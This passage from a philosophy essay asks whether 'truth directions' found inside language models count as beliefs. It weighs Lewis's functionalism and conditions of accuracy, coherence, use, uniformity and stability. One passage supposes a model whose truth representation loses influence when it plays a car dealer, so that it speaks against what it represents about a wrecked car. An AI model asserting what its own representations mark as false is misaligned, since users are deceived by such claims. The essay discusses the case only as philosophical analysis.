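Without uniformity, one direction might track truth about geography and another truth about arithmetic. Each can then be a belief about its own subject. Lewis allowed pain to be one state in humans and another in mollusks, and there is no obvious reason why beliefs about cities should resemble beliefs about numbers any more closely than that. Someone who thinks "belief" names a natural kind should be more worried, since uniformity is the only condition that concerns a shared structure.

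If the direction meets every condition except use, it is like the dog's group C or the rings of the tree. It carries accurate and coherent information that makes no difference to what the model does. A realizer functionalist should say that this direction isn't a belief, and should look for another that is. Meeting three of the four conditions isn't enough here, because they don't matter equally.

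A failure of accuracy is less serious. The model trained on forged encyclopedias would have a direction that was coherent and useful to it but wrong about nearly everything. Beliefs can be false, so a realizer functionalist who shares Lewis's concern for reasonableness can count this state as a belief. If the errors were unrelated to the model's training text, the case for belief would be much weaker, because nothing would connect the state to evidence.

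Coherence is the hardest condition, and Mendozza and Søgaard's models fell short of it. If a direction tracks the facts and guides the output but classifies related statements somewhat inconsistently, it is a near-realizer. Lewis's theory doesn't specify exactly how coherent a state must be, but it suggests a comparison with people, who are the clear cases. Psychologists could in principle measure how consistent an average person's judgments are across rewordings of a question. A model that did as well as people would be hard to rule out for lack of coherence.

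Lewis would also want to know which population to consider. A direction in one model has no exact counterpart in another, because the same list of numbers can represent something different in a network with different weights. So the natural population might be a single model's conversations, which all start from the same weights. Researchers can run thousands of them, which gives better evidence of what a state typically does than anyone has about people. Suppose the truth direction guides the model's output in nearly all its conversations but loses its influence when the model plays the car dealer. Lewis could say the model still believes the car is a wreck, just as he says the madman is still in pain. A functionalist who looks only at that one conversation would say it doesn't. However, Lewis had people and Martians in mind, and it is unclear whether conversations can form a population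 in his sense.

Herrmann and Levinstein aren't sure whether stability over time should be a fifth condition, and they would rather wait until researchers can measure it. People's beliefs mostly last from day to day, but a standard model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone adds a memory. A user may convince it that a shop has closed, and in the next conversation it will recommend the shop again.

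Much of the present disagreement about models comes from missing evidence. Nobody has shown in general whether steering changes a model's plans as well as its answers, whether its representations persist when the stakes change, or which representations it uses when it plays a role. Goldstein and Levinstein say the evidence about action is unclear, Friedman and Duede ask for tests that would distinguish belief from acceptance, and both pairs have named results that should change their views.

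Suppose tests find a direction in a language model that guides its plans, stays the same whatever the stakes and changes with evidence, but is only moderately coherent and disappears at the end of each conversation. Two researchers could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the model believes that Paris is in France, and another probe wouldn't settle the question. Herrmann and Levinstein would probably accept this, because they ask whether a representation can "fruitfully play the role of belief", which depends partly on what people need the word for. The direction may be enough like a belief for an engineer who wants to predict what the model will say about Paris, but it isn't for a company that wants to know whether the model will remember its safety rules tomorrow.
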